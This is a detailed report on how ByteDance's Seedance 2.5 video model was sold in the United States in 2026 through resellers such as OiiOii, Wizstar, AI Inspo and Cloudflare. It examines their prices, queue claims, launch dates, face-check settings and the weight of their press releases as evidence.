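Content Credentials can also disappear before a video reaches the user. They are part of the video file, and a platform that compresses the video again or adds its own logo may remove them unless its software is designed to keep them.

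Customers with ByteDance's approval have more freedom. The Decoder reported that approved BytePlus customers could use a library of more than 10,000 virtual people, or use real people with their explicit permission. fal has a separate approval process for faces and "additional IP permissions" on its US-hosted version of Seedance 2.0. The IP permissions are presumably for customers such as studios that want to generate characters they own. Cloudflare's avatar setting for Seedance 2.5 suggests a similar check on faces.

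The filters on faces and copyrighted characters, which matter most to the studios, probably apply to API customers in some form. Labels and moderation depend more on the seller. The age limit does too, because BytePlus deals directly with the platform and not with the person who types the prompt.

### Country limits and US rules

BytePlus left the United States off its list for Seedance 2.0 in the spring, but there is no sign that it did so for Seedance 2.5. ByteDance's launch post said only that API access was "coming soon via BytePlus ModelArk", and mentioned no countries. Atlas Cloud's *Seedance 2.5 Now Live* warns developers that neither BytePlus nor Volcano Engine publishes country restrictions that Atlas Cloud could verify. As a reseller, Atlas Cloud has a motive to make ByteDance's rules sound obscure, because it wants developers to buy from it rather than from ByteDance, but it should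 also know its supplier's rules better than most.

BytePlus has no published rule against American customers, but it may still turn some away when they register or set limits in private contracts. Several American companies sold Seedance 2.5 in August, so any such limits did not keep the model out of the United States.

BytePlus has also tried to sell to businesses through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online shop for business software, where it is the seller of *Dreamina Seedance 2.0*. Customers negotiate a private price, commit to a volume of tokens and pay through their Amazon bill. The listing does not specify which countries can buy, and it has no customer reviews, so it does not show whether BytePlus found any buyers.

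There seems to be no US rule against reselling Seedance. The closest thing to an official position is a March letter in which Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Peter Welch, a Democrat, asked ByteDance to shut down Seedance 2.0. *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’*, published by Senator Blackburn's office, cites a user who claimed to have copied the most expensive shot in the film *F1* for nine cents. The senators accuse ByteDance of defying copyright law, but their letter does not legally oblige the company to withdraw the product.

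Copyright law applies to American platforms that sell Seedance 2.5, and a studio could sue a company in California more easily than one in Beijing. These platforms therefore take on some legal risk that ByteDance avoids by not serving US consumers itself.

### A deliberate route or a by-product

In August, ByteDance may have deliberately used outside sellers to reach American customers while keeping its own apps out of the US market. Or it may simply have opened an API to everyone, and some of the companies that signed up happened to be American.

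Several facts suggest that ByteDance intended these sales. In *fal launches Seedance 2.0 API*, a press release on the financial news site Barchart, fal claims that ByteDance chose it as its enterprise partner for Seedance 2.0 and works with it on commercial terms and support. Fal has a commercial interest in making this claim, but its early start makes the claim more credible.

The American hosting is stronger evidence that ByteDance is interested in American customers. fal lets customers run Seedance 2.0 entirely on servers in the United States, at resolutions up to 4K. Because the model is closed, fal could not offer this without ByteDance's cooperation, and ByteDance would have little reason to cooperate if it were indifferent to American customers. It is unclear whether fal or ByteDance operates the servers. fal also sells Seedance 2.5, but advertises American hosting only for Seedance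 2.0.

ByteDance had also shown in the spring that it could keep the United States off the list. It seems not to have done so in August, when its own apps excluded the country, and it must have known that American companies such as Pika would sell the model there.

The history of Seedance 2.0 suggests that ByteDance was not planning to replace its own apps with outside sellers. ByteDance released that model to Americans in CapCut first, and fal followed two days later. If ByteDance had wanted middlemen to take the legal risk, it would have had more reason to use them in the spring, when the dispute was at its worst, than in August, when its relationship with the studios was much better.

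The August launch also did not centre on the United States. The first platforms reported to be live used the Chinese cloud, and companies in many countries could buy from BytePlus on the same terms. Dreamina's list also left out Canada, Australia and Africa, where outside sellers offered the model as they did in the United States.

ByteDance probably wanted American business customers and knowingly let outside companies serve them, but there is no good evidence that it kept Seedance 2.5 out of its own US apps to send people to those companies. If a US launch in CapCut can be dated to soon after August, that would suggest an ordinary staged rollout, as happened with Seedance 2.0. A clause about American customers in a reseller's contract would instead suggest that ByteDance meant to send them to resellers.

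## OiiOii AI: an animation platform that promised no queue

OiiOii AI is a website that makes animated videos from written ideas. It added Seedance 2.5 on 7 August 2026, within hours of the API opening, and promised that users would not have to queue for it. It also advertised video from $0.06 a second, about 42% below ByteDance's list price for the model at 480p.

The $0.06 price is probably for a cheaper model on the same site. The promise of no queue is harder to judge because OiiOii gave no waiting times and its users do not seem to have published any.

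### The company

According to the August press release, Naonao founded OiiOii in July 2025 after leading effects work for CapCut and Douyin/TikTok at ByteDance and running the animation business of Bilibili, a Chinese video site. The service officially launched in April 2026 and is expanding in the United States, Japan and Taiwan. OiiOii AI (2026) announced the American launch on 28 July, ten days before it added Seedance 2.5.

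The Chinese financial press gives a similar history. 刘 (2026) introduces *对话OiiOii国内业务负责人周爽*, an interview with Zhou Shuang, the head of OiiOii's business in China, by tracing the founder's career through WeChat, ByteDance, Bilibili and an anime community owned by the AI company StepFun. The August release puts Bilibili before ByteDance. 刘's account is only modest confirmation, since it may have come from the company.

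OiiOii says that more than 100,000 people signed up for 100 places in its beta test. 刘 also reports that 100,000 people were waiting at one point and that some users resold their invitation codes at a markup. The resale suggests that demand was real, though only the company could have counted the sign-ups. OiiOii is imprecise with its other figures, advertising more than 200 visual styles in its July release and more than 170 in its August release.

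Any company with API access could launch Seedance 2.5 on 7 August, and many did. Naonao's years at ByteDance are not evidence that OiiOii got the model early or cheaply.

OiiOii's American publicity is about people who have always wanted to make a cartoon. According to Zhou, most of its business in China comes from people who publish animation on social media and from makers of short serial dramas. The beta attracted hobbyists because it mainly used OpenAI's Sora, which was cheap at the time. By April, video had become noticeably more expensive to generate, and hobbyists were less willing to pay.

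### What OiiOii adds to the model

Seedance 2.5 turns one request into one clip. OiiOii's software handles the work before and between clips, using what the company calls seven agents, AI programs that each have their own job in the production. *OiiOii Review 2026* (gaga.art, 2026) lists them as an art director, a writer, a character designer, a storyboard artist, a scene designer, a music director and a product designer for merchandise such as keychains. Gaga.art, which has its own video tool, published the review during the beta.

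Suppose a user types one sentence about a lighthouse keeper who befriends a whale. The art director asks how long the film should be and in what format. The writer drafts a summary, a character list and a description of each shot, all of which the user can change. The character designer draws the keeper from three angles, and the storyboard artist generates the shots one by one. The user can have a bad shot redone before exporting the film with music. In the beta, a faster mode skipped these checks and returned a finished video in about ten minutes.

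The saved drawings matter most for longer stories. *Seedance 2.5之后，AI视频战争换了战场* (AI价值官, 2026) reports that OiiOii stores each character's face, build, hair and clothes under a "FaceID". It also saves scenes and props with their lighting so that later episodes can reuse them. The column praises every platform it covers, but gaga.art describes much the same system.

OiiOii says its agents use this material in every 30-second take, but it does not explain how. The obvious method is to attach the saved pictures to each request, since Seedance 2.5 accepts up to 30 reference images.

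Longer clips make this easier, but it is still necessary. A three-minute film needs at least 12 clips from Seedance 2.0 or six from Seedance 2.5, so the number of joins where a face could change falls from 11 to five.

All the features that the August release lists as new, from the 30-second takes to the synchronised sound, come from Seedance 2.5. ByteDance had announced nearly all of them a week earlier, and other platforms could offer them too. OiiOii's contribution is the workflow, which Naonao says spares users "hours of trial and error". There seems to be no independent test of that workflow with Seedance 2.5.

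Professional users wanted more control than the workflow first gave them. Zhou told 刘 that OiiOii originally hid some of its prompts, which suited people who wanted a video with one click. It now shows all of them and lets users rewrite them. It has also added a tool for selling Chinese dramas abroad. The tool breaks a finished episode into shots, characters and dialogue, then rebuilds it with different faces, settings and voices for another country.

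### What "full capacity" means

"Full capacity" may be a translation of 满血, literally "full blood", rather than a statement about servers. The term comes from video games, where it describes a character at full health, and technology companies use it for the complete version of a model as opposed to a reduced one. AI价值官 uses it for the version of Seedance 2.5 in Xiaoyunque, ByteDance's own tool for short dramas.

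Other sellers use similar English wording. The advertising platform KreadoAI offered "Full-Power Seedance 2.0" with no queue, and OiiOii itself advertised "full-capacity Seedance 2.0 access without queuing" in July. On this reading, OiiOii was promising the full model instead of a smaller version such as Seedance 2.0 mini.

The August release also uses the phrase for access, contrasting "full-capacity access" with waitlists and a "capped early-access tier". It doesn't specify how many jobs can run at once, any limit per user or the resolution, so a customer could hold OiiOii to little based on the phrase alone.

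### Why waiting time was a selling point

In the week after Seedance 2.0's release in February, users were queuing for more than 10 hours a day, according to a review of Seedance 2.5 that 字母AI published on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. Outside companies had trouble getting the model because ByteDance at first restricted the API to invited customers.

The wait for Seedance 2.5 was frustrating in a different way, because the launch kept slipping. Atlas Cloud describes an email on 9 July that cancelled a planned release without giving a reason or a new date. Testers then heard they would get access on 20 July, but they did not. By 7 August, outside developers had known about the model for more than six weeks.

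OiiOii said "several platforms" were still limiting access on launch day, but did not name them. Dreamina may have been one, as it was releasing the model gradually to subscribers in selected regions. Some other sites required payment. DreamFort did not let new users spend their free credits on Seedance 2.5, and a third-party site called *Seedance 2.0* paused its free credits altogether. OiiOii sold special credits for the model, so it may have had a similar restriction.

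The word "queue" can refer to several kinds of delay. OiiOii could abolish waitlists and invitation codes by opening the feature to every account, but a job may still have to wait for a free server. OiiOii has less control over that wait because the model runs on ByteDance's machines, though it can buy a larger allowance. Atlas Cloud, for example, offers heavy users dedicated capacity and higher request limits.

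A platform can keep its promise of no queue as long as its allowance exceeds demand, which is easiest for a small service on its first day. OiiOii had been open to Americans for ten days, so it may well have had no queue on 7 August, but that would be weak evidence that users could avoid one on a busy evening in September.

Even without a queue, users wait minutes for a video to generate. Segmind shows about 234 seconds for one generation with Seedance 2.5, and OiiOii's agents need more time for the script and drawings. The closest figure to a measured wait at OiiOii is gaga.art's 5 to 10 minutes for a 30-second video, but it dates from the beta, which used older models.

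Two days before the Seedance 2.5 launch, OiiOii AI (2026) gave a more optimistic estimate, claiming that its music video feature could produce a first cut in about three minutes. At the speed Segmind shows, Seedance 2.5 would take longer than that to generate a single clip, so OiiOii must have assumed a faster model or a very short video.

"No queue" was also a common slogan. Neural4D's *Seedance 2.5 Official Launch* promised instant processing at 280 requests a second, against about 40 on other platforms. If every request were for a new video that took four minutes to make, Neural4D would have had about 67,000 videos in progress at once. The figure more likely includes small requests, such as checks on whether a video is ready. By contrast, the *Seedance 2.0* site told customers that most videos from the older model took one to five minutes, and up to 15 when queues were busy.

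### What $0.06 a second buys

OiiOii wrote in its press release about Seedance 2.5 that "Generation across OiiOii starts at $0.06 per second". That was the starting price for a platform with more than 30 models, and OiiOii did not say that it applied to Seedance 2.5. The sentence came directly after an offer on Seedance 2.5 credits, so a reader could easily take $0.06 as the price of that model.

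Several older or smaller models sold for about that much. Atlas Cloud charged $0.056 a second for Seedance 2.0 mini, and the advertising platform Coinis charged $0.06 for Seedance 1.5 Pro. OiiOii also offered H3, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, at a promotional price in China of 0.1 yuan (roughly $0.015) a second, according to AI价值官.

| Offer | Price per second |
|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 at 768p, OiiOii's promotion in China | about $0.015 |
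| Seedance 2.0 mini, Atlas Cloud | $0.056 |
| **OiiOii's advertised starting price** | **$0.06** |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro at 720p, Coinis | $0.06 |
| Seedance 2.0, Dreamina's starting price | $0.066 |
| Seedance 2.5, Dreamina's starting price | $0.097 |
| Seedance 2.5 at 480p, BytePlus list price | $0.103 |

Dreamina's prices are the best reason to think that OiiOii's $0.06 price does not apply to Seedance 2.5. ByteDance owns the model, yet its starting price on Dreamina was 62% higher than OiiOii's, even with a discount for new customers who committed to a year. The previous model also cost more than $0.06 on Dreamina.

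If OiiOii was quoting the cheapest model on its site, the H3 promotion suggests the figure would have been well below $0.06. But the promotion was temporary and priced in yuan, and OiiOii may charge more abroad.

The launch offer could also explain the figure of $0.06 a second. First-time buyers of Seedance 2.5 credits got twice the usual amount, which halved the price. If OiiOii normally charged $0.12 a second at 480p, 17% over the list price, the doubled credits would bring that down to $0.06. At 720p, reaching $0.06 would take a further discount, because half the list price is $0.116.

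The wording counts against this explanation, though not decisively. The release's subtitle lists double credits "plus" generation from $0.06, as if they were separate offers. The special credits also suggest that OiiOii priced Seedance 2.5 separately from its other models. The reseller APIYI did the same later that month because Volcano Engine charges more per token for the new model, according to APIYI's *Seedance 2.5 moves to its own SeeDance25 group* (2026).

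OiiOii would need a bulk discount of 42% off the list price to break even on video at 480p, and 74% at 720p, before paying for its agents or its staff. AI价值官 says that LibTV, a rival platform, uses its volume to bargain for lower prices on Seedance, but gives no percentage and does not say the same of OiiOii.

At a press briefing in June, a reporter asked Tan Dai, president of ByteDance's Volcano Engine, about a rumour that Seedance earned a gross margin of 70%, which would leave plenty of room for discounts. According to 字母AI, Tan replied that the revenue figures in circulation were too high and that Seedance was underpriced, though a supplier has an obvious interest in calling its prices low.

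OiiOii may have been willing to lose money on new customers. Zhou acknowledged a price war among AI video platforms in July, but said the company did not want to win users simply by burning cash or cutting prices. A limited loss on each customer's first purchase would be consistent with that, but selling Seedance 2.5 to everyone at $0.06 would not.

OiiOii's credit prices could show which of these explanations is right, but its press releases give neither the price of a credit nor the number of credits used per second of Seedance 2.5 video. The only earlier figure is gaga.art's estimate that finished animation cost about $10 a minute, or $0.17 a second, during the beta. That estimate covers the script, drawings and music as well as the video.

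If the double credits did bring Seedance 2.5 down to $0.06 a second, and OiiOii paid list price, a new customer would have paid $1.80 for a 30-second 480p clip that cost OiiOii $3.08.

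## Wizstar and AI Inspo: the model as one item on a menu

Wizstar and AI Inspo are websites where users choose among several companies' AI models, and both say they added Seedance 2.5 on 7 August 2026. Wizstar, which mainly sells video and avatar tools to businesses, gave everyone free use of a rival model, MiniMax H3, but required $0.99 or a membership to unlock Seedance 2.5. AI Inspo gave new users free credits and announced no price.

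Wizstar probably lost money on each customer who paid $0.99 and used all the credits included. The payment most likely bought credits for 30 seconds of video, and generating that much with Seedance 2.5 would cost at least $3.08 at ByteDance's list price. Most of the evidence about Wizstar and AI Inspo comes from press releases they paid to distribute.

### What Wizstar sells

Wizstar's main product is AI avatars, computer-generated presenters that read a script or answer customers' questions. *Beyond Content Creation* (2026), the company's release of 29 July, advertised avatar videos in more than 75 languages and livestreams that run around the clock without a human host. Its picture is captioned "Wizstar Official Launch", so the site may have been only nine days old when it added Seedance 2.5.

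A week earlier, Wizstar (2026) had named Samsung, the appliance maker Midea and several carmakers as customers. It claimed that one carmaker, Leapmotor, increased its conversion of sales leads by 44% with an avatar of its chief operating officer. Wizstar gave no starting figure or time period, and a carmaker's interest in avatars is weak evidence of demand for Seedance 2.5.

Wizstar also promoted itself with avatars on Product Hunt, a site where people vote for new products. It came first on 21 August with 323 votes, according to hunted.space, which tracks these launches. Wizstar did not mention Seedance in its Product Hunt pitch.

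### What $0.99 bought

Wizstar (2026) announced the offer on 5 August, two days before the API opened. Users who paid $0.99 or subscribed to any plan would receive at least 30 seconds of video credits as a bonus.

The launch announcement is less clear about who received the bonus 30 seconds. Wizstar (2026) again gave the two ways to unlock the model, but mentioned the bonus only after the words "any Wizstar membership plan, which also includes". Read strictly, this gives the bonus only to members. But the earlier wording is clearer, and Wizstar did not announce a change, so the bonus probably came with either payment.

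If customers spent the credits on Seedance 2.5, $0.99 did not cover the cost. Wizstar may have paid less than list price, since even small buyers could get a discount. The reseller APIYI (2026) measured its own prices on 28 August. Its price for 30 seconds at 720p was $5.37, more than a fifth below BytePlus's rate. It charged $0.40 for five seconds at 480p, or $2.41 for 30 seconds at the same rate.

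| 30 seconds of Seedance 2.5 | Cost | Loss after the $0.99 payment |
|---|---|---|
| 480p, through APIYI | $2.41 | $1.42 |
| 480p, BytePlus list price | $3.08 | $2.09 |
| 720p, through APIYI | $5.37 | $4.38 |
| 720p, BytePlus list price | $6.93 | $5.94 |

To break even, Wizstar would have needed a discount of 68% off the list price at 480p and 86% at 720p.

Wizstar did not specify the resolution, or even say that the credits were for Seedance 2.5. They could have been for its avatars, which are much cheaper. A Product Hunt commenter calculated that avatars cost about one credit per second, and a credit costs about 0.7 cents on the cheapest plan in GetApp's *Wizstar*, a software directory entry. At that rate, thirty seconds of avatar video would be worth about 20 cents. But people who had just paid to unlock Seedance 2.5 would expect to use their bonus on it, and Wizstar would have had many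 complaints if they could not.

The $0.99 was an entry fee, so customers presumably had to buy credits once the bonus ran out. GetApp's September entry lists three plans:

| Plan | Monthly price | Credits | Price per credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starter | $8.99 | 1,310 | 0.69 cents |
| Plus | $36.27 | 2,690 | 1.35 cents |
| Pro | $166.32 | 13,040 | 1.28 cents |

Larger plans usually have cheaper credits, so the Starter price may itself be an introductory offer. The Starter plan includes "up to 32 videos" a month, or about 40 credits each, which comes to 27 cents per video. The shortest clip Seedance 2.5 can make, four seconds at 480p, costs 41 cents at list price, so Wizstar probably based the 32-video figure on a cheaper model.

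If Wizstar paid list price, the $8.99 fee would cover 87 seconds of Seedance 2.5 at 480p, or 39 seconds at 720p. A new member who used the 30 bonus seconds at 720p would leave the company with $2.06 of the first month's fee for everything else.

### Why sell below cost beside a free rival

A small payment deters some of the people who open several accounts to collect free credits. It also gives Wizstar a customer with a payment method, who is probably easier to sell a membership to than someone who has never paid. Wizstar can also limit its loss per customer by not giving away credits after the first 30 seconds.

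The free model, MiniMax H3, gives everyone else a reason to visit. It makes clips of up to 15 seconds with sound, which is enough for many advertisements, and its maximum resolution of 2K is higher than Seedance 2.5's 720p. Wizstar presented Seedance 2.5 as the upgrade for "more advanced" work. Its clearest advantage over H3 was the 30-second take, and users could compare the two models before deciding whether to pay.

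Unlimited free use of H3 could have cost Wizstar far more than the $0.99 offer, unless MiniMax charged it very little. MiniMax released H3 on 31 July, the same day Seedance 2.5 was released. OiiOii's cheap H3 promotion in China suggests MiniMax may have been subsidising platforms to compete with ByteDance, though there is no direct evidence of a deal with Wizstar.

H3 is not obviously cheap at its normal price. AnotherWrapper's *MiniMax H3 vs Seedance 2.5*, a price tracker, lists H3 at $0.65 per video and Seedance 2.5 at $0.51, but those prices are probably for different resolutions. The Seedance figure matches BytePlus's price for five seconds at 480p, and H3's lowest resolution is 768p, according to DomoAI (2026), an anime video platform that sells both models. Five seconds of Seedance 2.5 at 720p costs $1.16.

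Other companies also sold Seedance 2.5 below cost to attract subscribers. In late August, Melius' *Free Seedance 2.5 for 7 days* promised customers on its Growth plan 25 free seconds of 720p video every hour, worth $5.78 at list price. Wizstar's one-time bonus was modest by comparison.

ByteDance later did much the same in its own app. From 21 October, Dreamina offered eligible Americans a first month for $0.29, or by its own calculation about $0.0068 per second of Seedance 2.5 video at 720p. At that rate, $0.29 buys roughly 43 seconds of video, which would cost an API customer almost $10. The membership then renews at the price shown at checkout unless the customer cancels. Americans could therefore use Seedance 2.5 in Dreamina by late October, although ByteDance had left the United States off its list in July.

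### AI Inspo's shorter list

AI Inspo generates video, images and music in a web browser. On 13 August AI Inspo (2026) announced from Hong Kong that it had offered Seedance 2.5 since 7 August, alongside Google's Veo 3, Kling 3.0 and MiniMax H3.

The announcement praises Seedance 2.5's ability to combine text, images, video and audio. It is more specific about AI Inspo, where the model "enables both text-to-video and image-to-video generation". A user might upload a photograph of a shoe, describe an advertisement and get a clip with sound. The company does not clearly promise that users can also upload a video for the model to imitate.

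Cloudflare and Dreamina (2026) list many more functions for Seedance 2.5.

| Function | In AI Inspo's announcement |
|---|---|
| Video from text or an image | Yes |
| Clips of up to 30 seconds with sound | Yes |
| Choice of length, aspect ratio and resolution | Yes |
| Control of camera movement | Yes |
| Video and audio as references | For the model, but not clearly for the site |
| Up to 50 reference files | No |
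| Chosen first and last frames | No |
| Editing part of a finished video | No |
| Extending a finished video | No |
| Rough 3D scenes as a guide | No |

AI Inspo may offer some of the missing functions without advertising them. But leaving out video input would simplify pricing, because the site would not have to charge for the user's footage. Billing can be an obstacle. On 19 August, APIYI's *SeeDance 2.5 is not yet live* (2026) attributed APIYI's own delay to the new billing rules.

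AI Inspo also wrongly wrote that Seedance 2.5 "adds native audio" compared with the previous version. Seedance 2.0 already generated sound together with the picture, as *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reported in April.

The announcement calls the site "cost-effective" but gives neither a price per second nor the number of free credits. TopAI.tools' *What is AI InSpo?*, a directory entry from before AI Inspo added Seedance 2.5, lists a free tier, a Lite plan at $9.09 a week and a Pro plan at $27.27 a week. The price per second of video can't be calculated without the number of credits in each plan.

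AI Inspo's weekly billing makes its plans look cheaper than they are. Lite comes to about $39 a month, more than four times the price of Wizstar's Starter plan, though it may include more video. If AI Inspo paid list price for Seedance 2.5 and spent the whole weekly fee on it, a Lite subscriber could make 39 seconds of 720p video each week. Wizstar's Starter fee would cover about that much in a month.

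Wizstar used Seedance 2.5 to turn visitors into paying customers, while AI Inspo used it to attract people who might sign up for free credits. Neither explained how its own tools improved the model's videos. Wizstar's launch announcement lists avatars and Seedance 2.5 as parts of the same platform but doesn't show them working together, for example with an avatar presenting a product inside a Seedance scene.

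### Who was first

Wizstar was one of several sellers that claimed to have offered Seedance 2.5 early. Bidnex claimed in *First to Integrate Seedance 2.5!* (2026) that it was the first to integrate the model, which it added to AlgoVideo, its tool for making marketing videos for online sellers, and AlgoMovie, its tool for making comic dramas. Atlas Cloud also claimed to have the model first, in a Vietnamese banner on *Seedance 2.5 vs MiniMax H3*. DomoAI launched the model on 19 August and did not claim to be early.

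| Seller | Date of announcement | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamina | 3 August | "first global platform" |
| Wizstar | 5 August | "among the first" |
| AlgoVideo and AlgoMovie | 7 August | "the first to integrate" |
| Atlas Cloud | Undated | First to have the model |
| AI Inspo | 13 August | Available since 7 August |
| DomoAI | 19 August | None |

Dreamina, ByteDance's own app, has the best claim to the first release outside China. Before the launch, ByteDance reserved the "global first release" for the app in Dreamina's *Seedance 2.5 Release Date and Availability*.

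If Bidnex's claim means that no other outside company was earlier, it is almost certainly wrong. Bidnex dates the API's opening to 7 August, and IT之家 named six other platforms that went live when the API opened. Bidnex gives no time of day that would put it ahead of them.

Wizstar's claim to be "among the first" is loosely true. Its launch announcement appeared at 14:59 UTC, about nine hours after the API opened and three hours after OiiOii AI's. Wizstar may have made the model available before announcing it, as companies sometimes do.

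*Get 33 Days of Unlimited Seedance 2.5* (2026), an offer from the video platform Higgsfield, is dated 6 August. It looks earlier than the others, but the date alone does not prove that Higgsfield had early access, because it was still 11 p.m. on 6 August in California when the API opened in Beijing on 7 August. The 33 days also start when a customer's access activates, so Higgsfield could have sold the offer before the model was ready.

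### What the press releases prove

A press release normally shows that a company advertised a product on a certain date. It is weaker evidence that customers could use the product, because the services that distribute releases do not vouch for them. Send2Press, which distributed AI Inspo's announcement, says the company is "solely responsible for its accuracy". The Indonesian news site that published Wizstar's 5 August release has a similar disclaimer.

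Some companies advertised Seedance 2.5 before they could plausibly sell it. Barchart's *Seedance 2.5 Released*, a paid release from a site called Seedance 2.0 AI, was online by 21 June, two days before ByteDance previewed the model. It told readers they could already use Seedance 2.5 in a browser without a queue. By mid-July, IPS News' *Top 10 Seedance 2.5 AI Video Tools by Pricing Model in 2026* was ranking ten platforms that supposedly ran the model, with monthly prices, though ByteDance had not yet released it. A few of the ten might have been in ByteDance's business test, but that would not justify telling the public that all of them could deliver the model.

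The same thing happened with Seedance 2.0. On 10 February, two days before ByteDance launched that model, Seedance AI (2026) announced that it was available on the company's "official website". Eleven days later, when ByteDance had still not opened the API to the public, Seedance2ai.online (2026) described the same site as a platform "built around the Seedance 2.0 model".

Wizstar's and AI Inspo's claims are more believable because anyone with an account could buy access from 7 August. GetApp's September entry also lists Seedance 2.5 in Wizstar's Starter plan, although directories often get such details from the seller. The only source for AI Inspo's start date is the company's own statement, made six days later. AI Inspo (2026) also sent the announcement through PR Newswire, with one word changed in the headline, but a second copy does not make the date more certain.

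The announcements do not show how many people used Seedance 2.5 on either site, how much they spent or whether they liked the results. Software Advice's *Wizstar*, a directory page that invites customer reviews, has no user ratings. DomoAI did give an example of finished work, an 80-second film by a Japanese creator called JPN GIRL, but the film was finished before DomoAI announced Seedance 2.5, and the company did not specify which model had made it.

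## Cloudflare's model catalog: a US company forwards requests to ByteDance

Cloudflare is an American company best known for protecting websites from attacks and delivering their pages quickly. It also sells developers access to AI models, and by 13 August 2026 its catalog included Seedance 2.5. Cloudflare forwards each request to ByteDance rather than running the model itself. It then returns the finished video and bills the developer, who does not need a ByteDance account.

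Cloudflare probably adds about 5% to ByteDance's list price. Although the developer buys through an American company, ByteDance still receives the prompts and uploaded files.

### Hosted and forwarded models

Cloudflare built its AI business as two products. Workers AI runs models on chips that Cloudflare manages, and AI Gateway passes requests to models that other companies run. In *Unifying Workers AI and AI Gateway into a single AI control plane*, Chen and Lu announced on 7 August that Cloudflare was merging the two, so that developers could call either kind of model in the same way and pay from one balance. ByteDance opened the Seedance 2.5 API the same day, but the post does not mention Seedance, so the timing was probably a coincidence.

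The merger makes it easier to mistake a forwarded model for a hosted one. Cloudflare lists both kinds in one catalog and labels each model "Cloudflare-hosted" or "Third-party". Seedance 2.5 and Google's Veo 3.1 are both labeled "Third-party". Developers type names beginning with "@cf/" for hosted models and "bytedance/seedance-2.5" for Seedance 2.5.

Kimi K2.7 Code, a programming model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one of the hosted models. Moonshot publishes the model's weights, so Cloudflare could install a copy, which it opened to developers on 12 June. Developers can therefore use the model without sending anything to Moonshot.

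When its own machines are full, Cloudflare plans to pass Kimi requests to Moonshot or another company that runs the same weights. It has no such backup for Seedance 2.5. AI Gateway can retry a failed request up to five times, according to Cloudflare's *Changelog*, but retrying does not help if ByteDance's service is down.

Cloudflare could host a closed model if the owner agreed. It already runs Deepgram's Nova-3, a speech recognition model whose weights are not public. There is no sign that ByteDance has offered Cloudflare such an arrangement for Seedance 2.5.

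Cloudflare probably buys access directly from ByteDance, not a reseller. In April, Cloudflare named ByteDance among the companies that "will provide their models through AI Gateway". The sample code for Seedance 2.5 also uses pictures from a BytePlus documentation server.

### A request from start to finish

The developer first buys credits from Cloudflare. The developer's program then calls the function env.AI.run with the model's name and a few settings. In Cloudflare's simplest example, the settings are a one-sentence prompt about a golden retriever, a duration of five seconds and a resolution of 720p.

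Cloudflare now needs a key that ByteDance will accept. Cloudflare's *Unified Billing* sets out the general order in which the gateway looks for one. The gateway first tries a key in the request, then one that the developer has stored with Cloudflare. If it finds neither, it uses Cloudflare's own credentials and deducts the price from the developer's credits.

The sample reply contains the word "Completed", the web address of the finished video and a keySource field set to "Unified". That value means the request used unified billing, so Cloudflare supplied the key and charged the credits. ByteDance presumably bills Cloudflare for the video.

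The example shows no job number between the call and the finished video, so Cloudflare seems to check repeatedly for the developer whether the video is ready, as Vercel does. The sample video has a Cloudflare address, but it is a demonstration file, and real videos may have a different kind of link. BytePlus's links expire after 24 hours, so it is safer for developers to save their videos promptly in case they receive one.

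A developer who relies on Cloudflare's key cannot fix a problem with that key. Since 6 October, Cloudflare has returned a general "service unavailable" error when a provider rejects it.

Some developers may prefer to use their own key, for example because they have negotiated a discount with BytePlus. If Cloudflare accepts such keys for Seedance 2.5, a developer who forgets to include one could pay list price through Cloudflare without noticing. On 14 September Cloudflare added a setting that makes requests without a key fail instead.

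### What developers could ask for

Cloudflare's interface supports most of the features ByteDance had announced for the model, including editing videos, extending them, and choosing their first and last frames. A Cloudflare technical file from late August lists the permitted values.

| Setting | Options for Seedance 2.5 |
|---|---|
| Length | 4 to 30 seconds, or automatic; 5 by default |
| Resolution | 480p or 720p; 720p by default |
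| Frame rate | 24 frames per second |
| Aspect ratio | Six fixed ratios, or matched to the reference |
| Reference files | Up to 30 images, 10 videos and 10 audio clips |
| File format | MP4 or MOV; MP4 by default |
| Watermark | Off by default |

MP4 files are smaller and play on more devices, while MOV files preserve colour better for editors who will adjust the footage later. The prompt is optional if the request includes a reference file, so a developer can send only a piece of music and have the model generate the visuals.

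When developers edit an existing video, they have to select the automatic length setting, and the model returns a clip about as long as the original.

Cloudflare warns that the setting for keeping the camera still has no effect because ByteDance does not support it. Cloudflare also accepts a seed for Seedance 2.5, a number that on many models lets a user generate the same result again, but does not guarantee that it will work.

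Developers who needed sharper video could use the older model, Seedance 2.0, which Cloudflare listed at resolutions up to 4K by late August, although with clips limited to 12 seconds. Cloudflare was slower than some other sellers to add higher resolutions for Seedance 2.5. Pika was selling 1080p video from the model before 16 September, while Cloudflare still listed 720p as the maximum on 21 September.

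### The virtual avatar setting

ByteDance's face checks can block pictures of people who do not exist. For example, a studio might generate a portrait of a fictional detective to use as the first frame of a video. If the portrait is realistic enough, the software may treat it as a photograph of a real person and refuse the request.

Telling ByteDance that the detective is invented may not help. APIYI, which faces the same problem, says the safety system does not rely on a statement that an image is AI-generated. Renaming or compressing the file does not help either. The customer has to register the picture as a trusted asset, which APIYI's customers do by uploading it to a separate website.

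Cloudflare reduces this to one setting, use_virtual_avatar, which is off by default. When a developer turns it on, Cloudflare sends the first frame, the last frame and any reference images through ByteDance's library of trusted avatars before the model generates the video. Cloudflare does not mention reference videos, so the setting may not help with footage of an invented character.

Cloudflare probably added the setting in the summer. A June copy of the page for *Seedance 2.0* doesn't have it, but a late-August copy does, along with an example that animates a picture from BytePlus's documentation.

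The setting suggests that ByteDance runs the face check after Cloudflare forwards the request. If Cloudflare ran the check, it could exempt an image itself and would not need ByteDance's library. APIYI's account supports this, because APIYI's customers encounter the same kind of check without using Cloudflare.

Cloudflare does not explain what happens if someone turns on the setting for a photograph of a real person. It says the setting is intended for virtual characters, and APIYI mentions a separate verification process for real people, so the library presumably has its own checks.

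Cloudflare also sells an optional filter called Guardrails, which uses the Llama Guard model to evaluate prompts and responses, according to a mid-August Cloudflare page. This version of Llama Guard works on text, so it could catch a prompt asking for forbidden content but could not recognise a famous face in the finished video. Cloudflare's customers depend on ByteDance or their own software to do that.

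### When Cloudflare added the model

Cloudflare most likely added Seedance 2.5 between 7 August, when ByteDance opened the API, and 13 August, the date of the earliest known copy of the listing. Cloudflare's changelog has entries for 5, 7 and 19 August, but none mentions the model.

The missing entry is not surprising, because Cloudflare mainly uses that changelog for new gateway functions, not for each outside model it adds. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did get an entry on 19 August, but that entry announced a half-price promotion.

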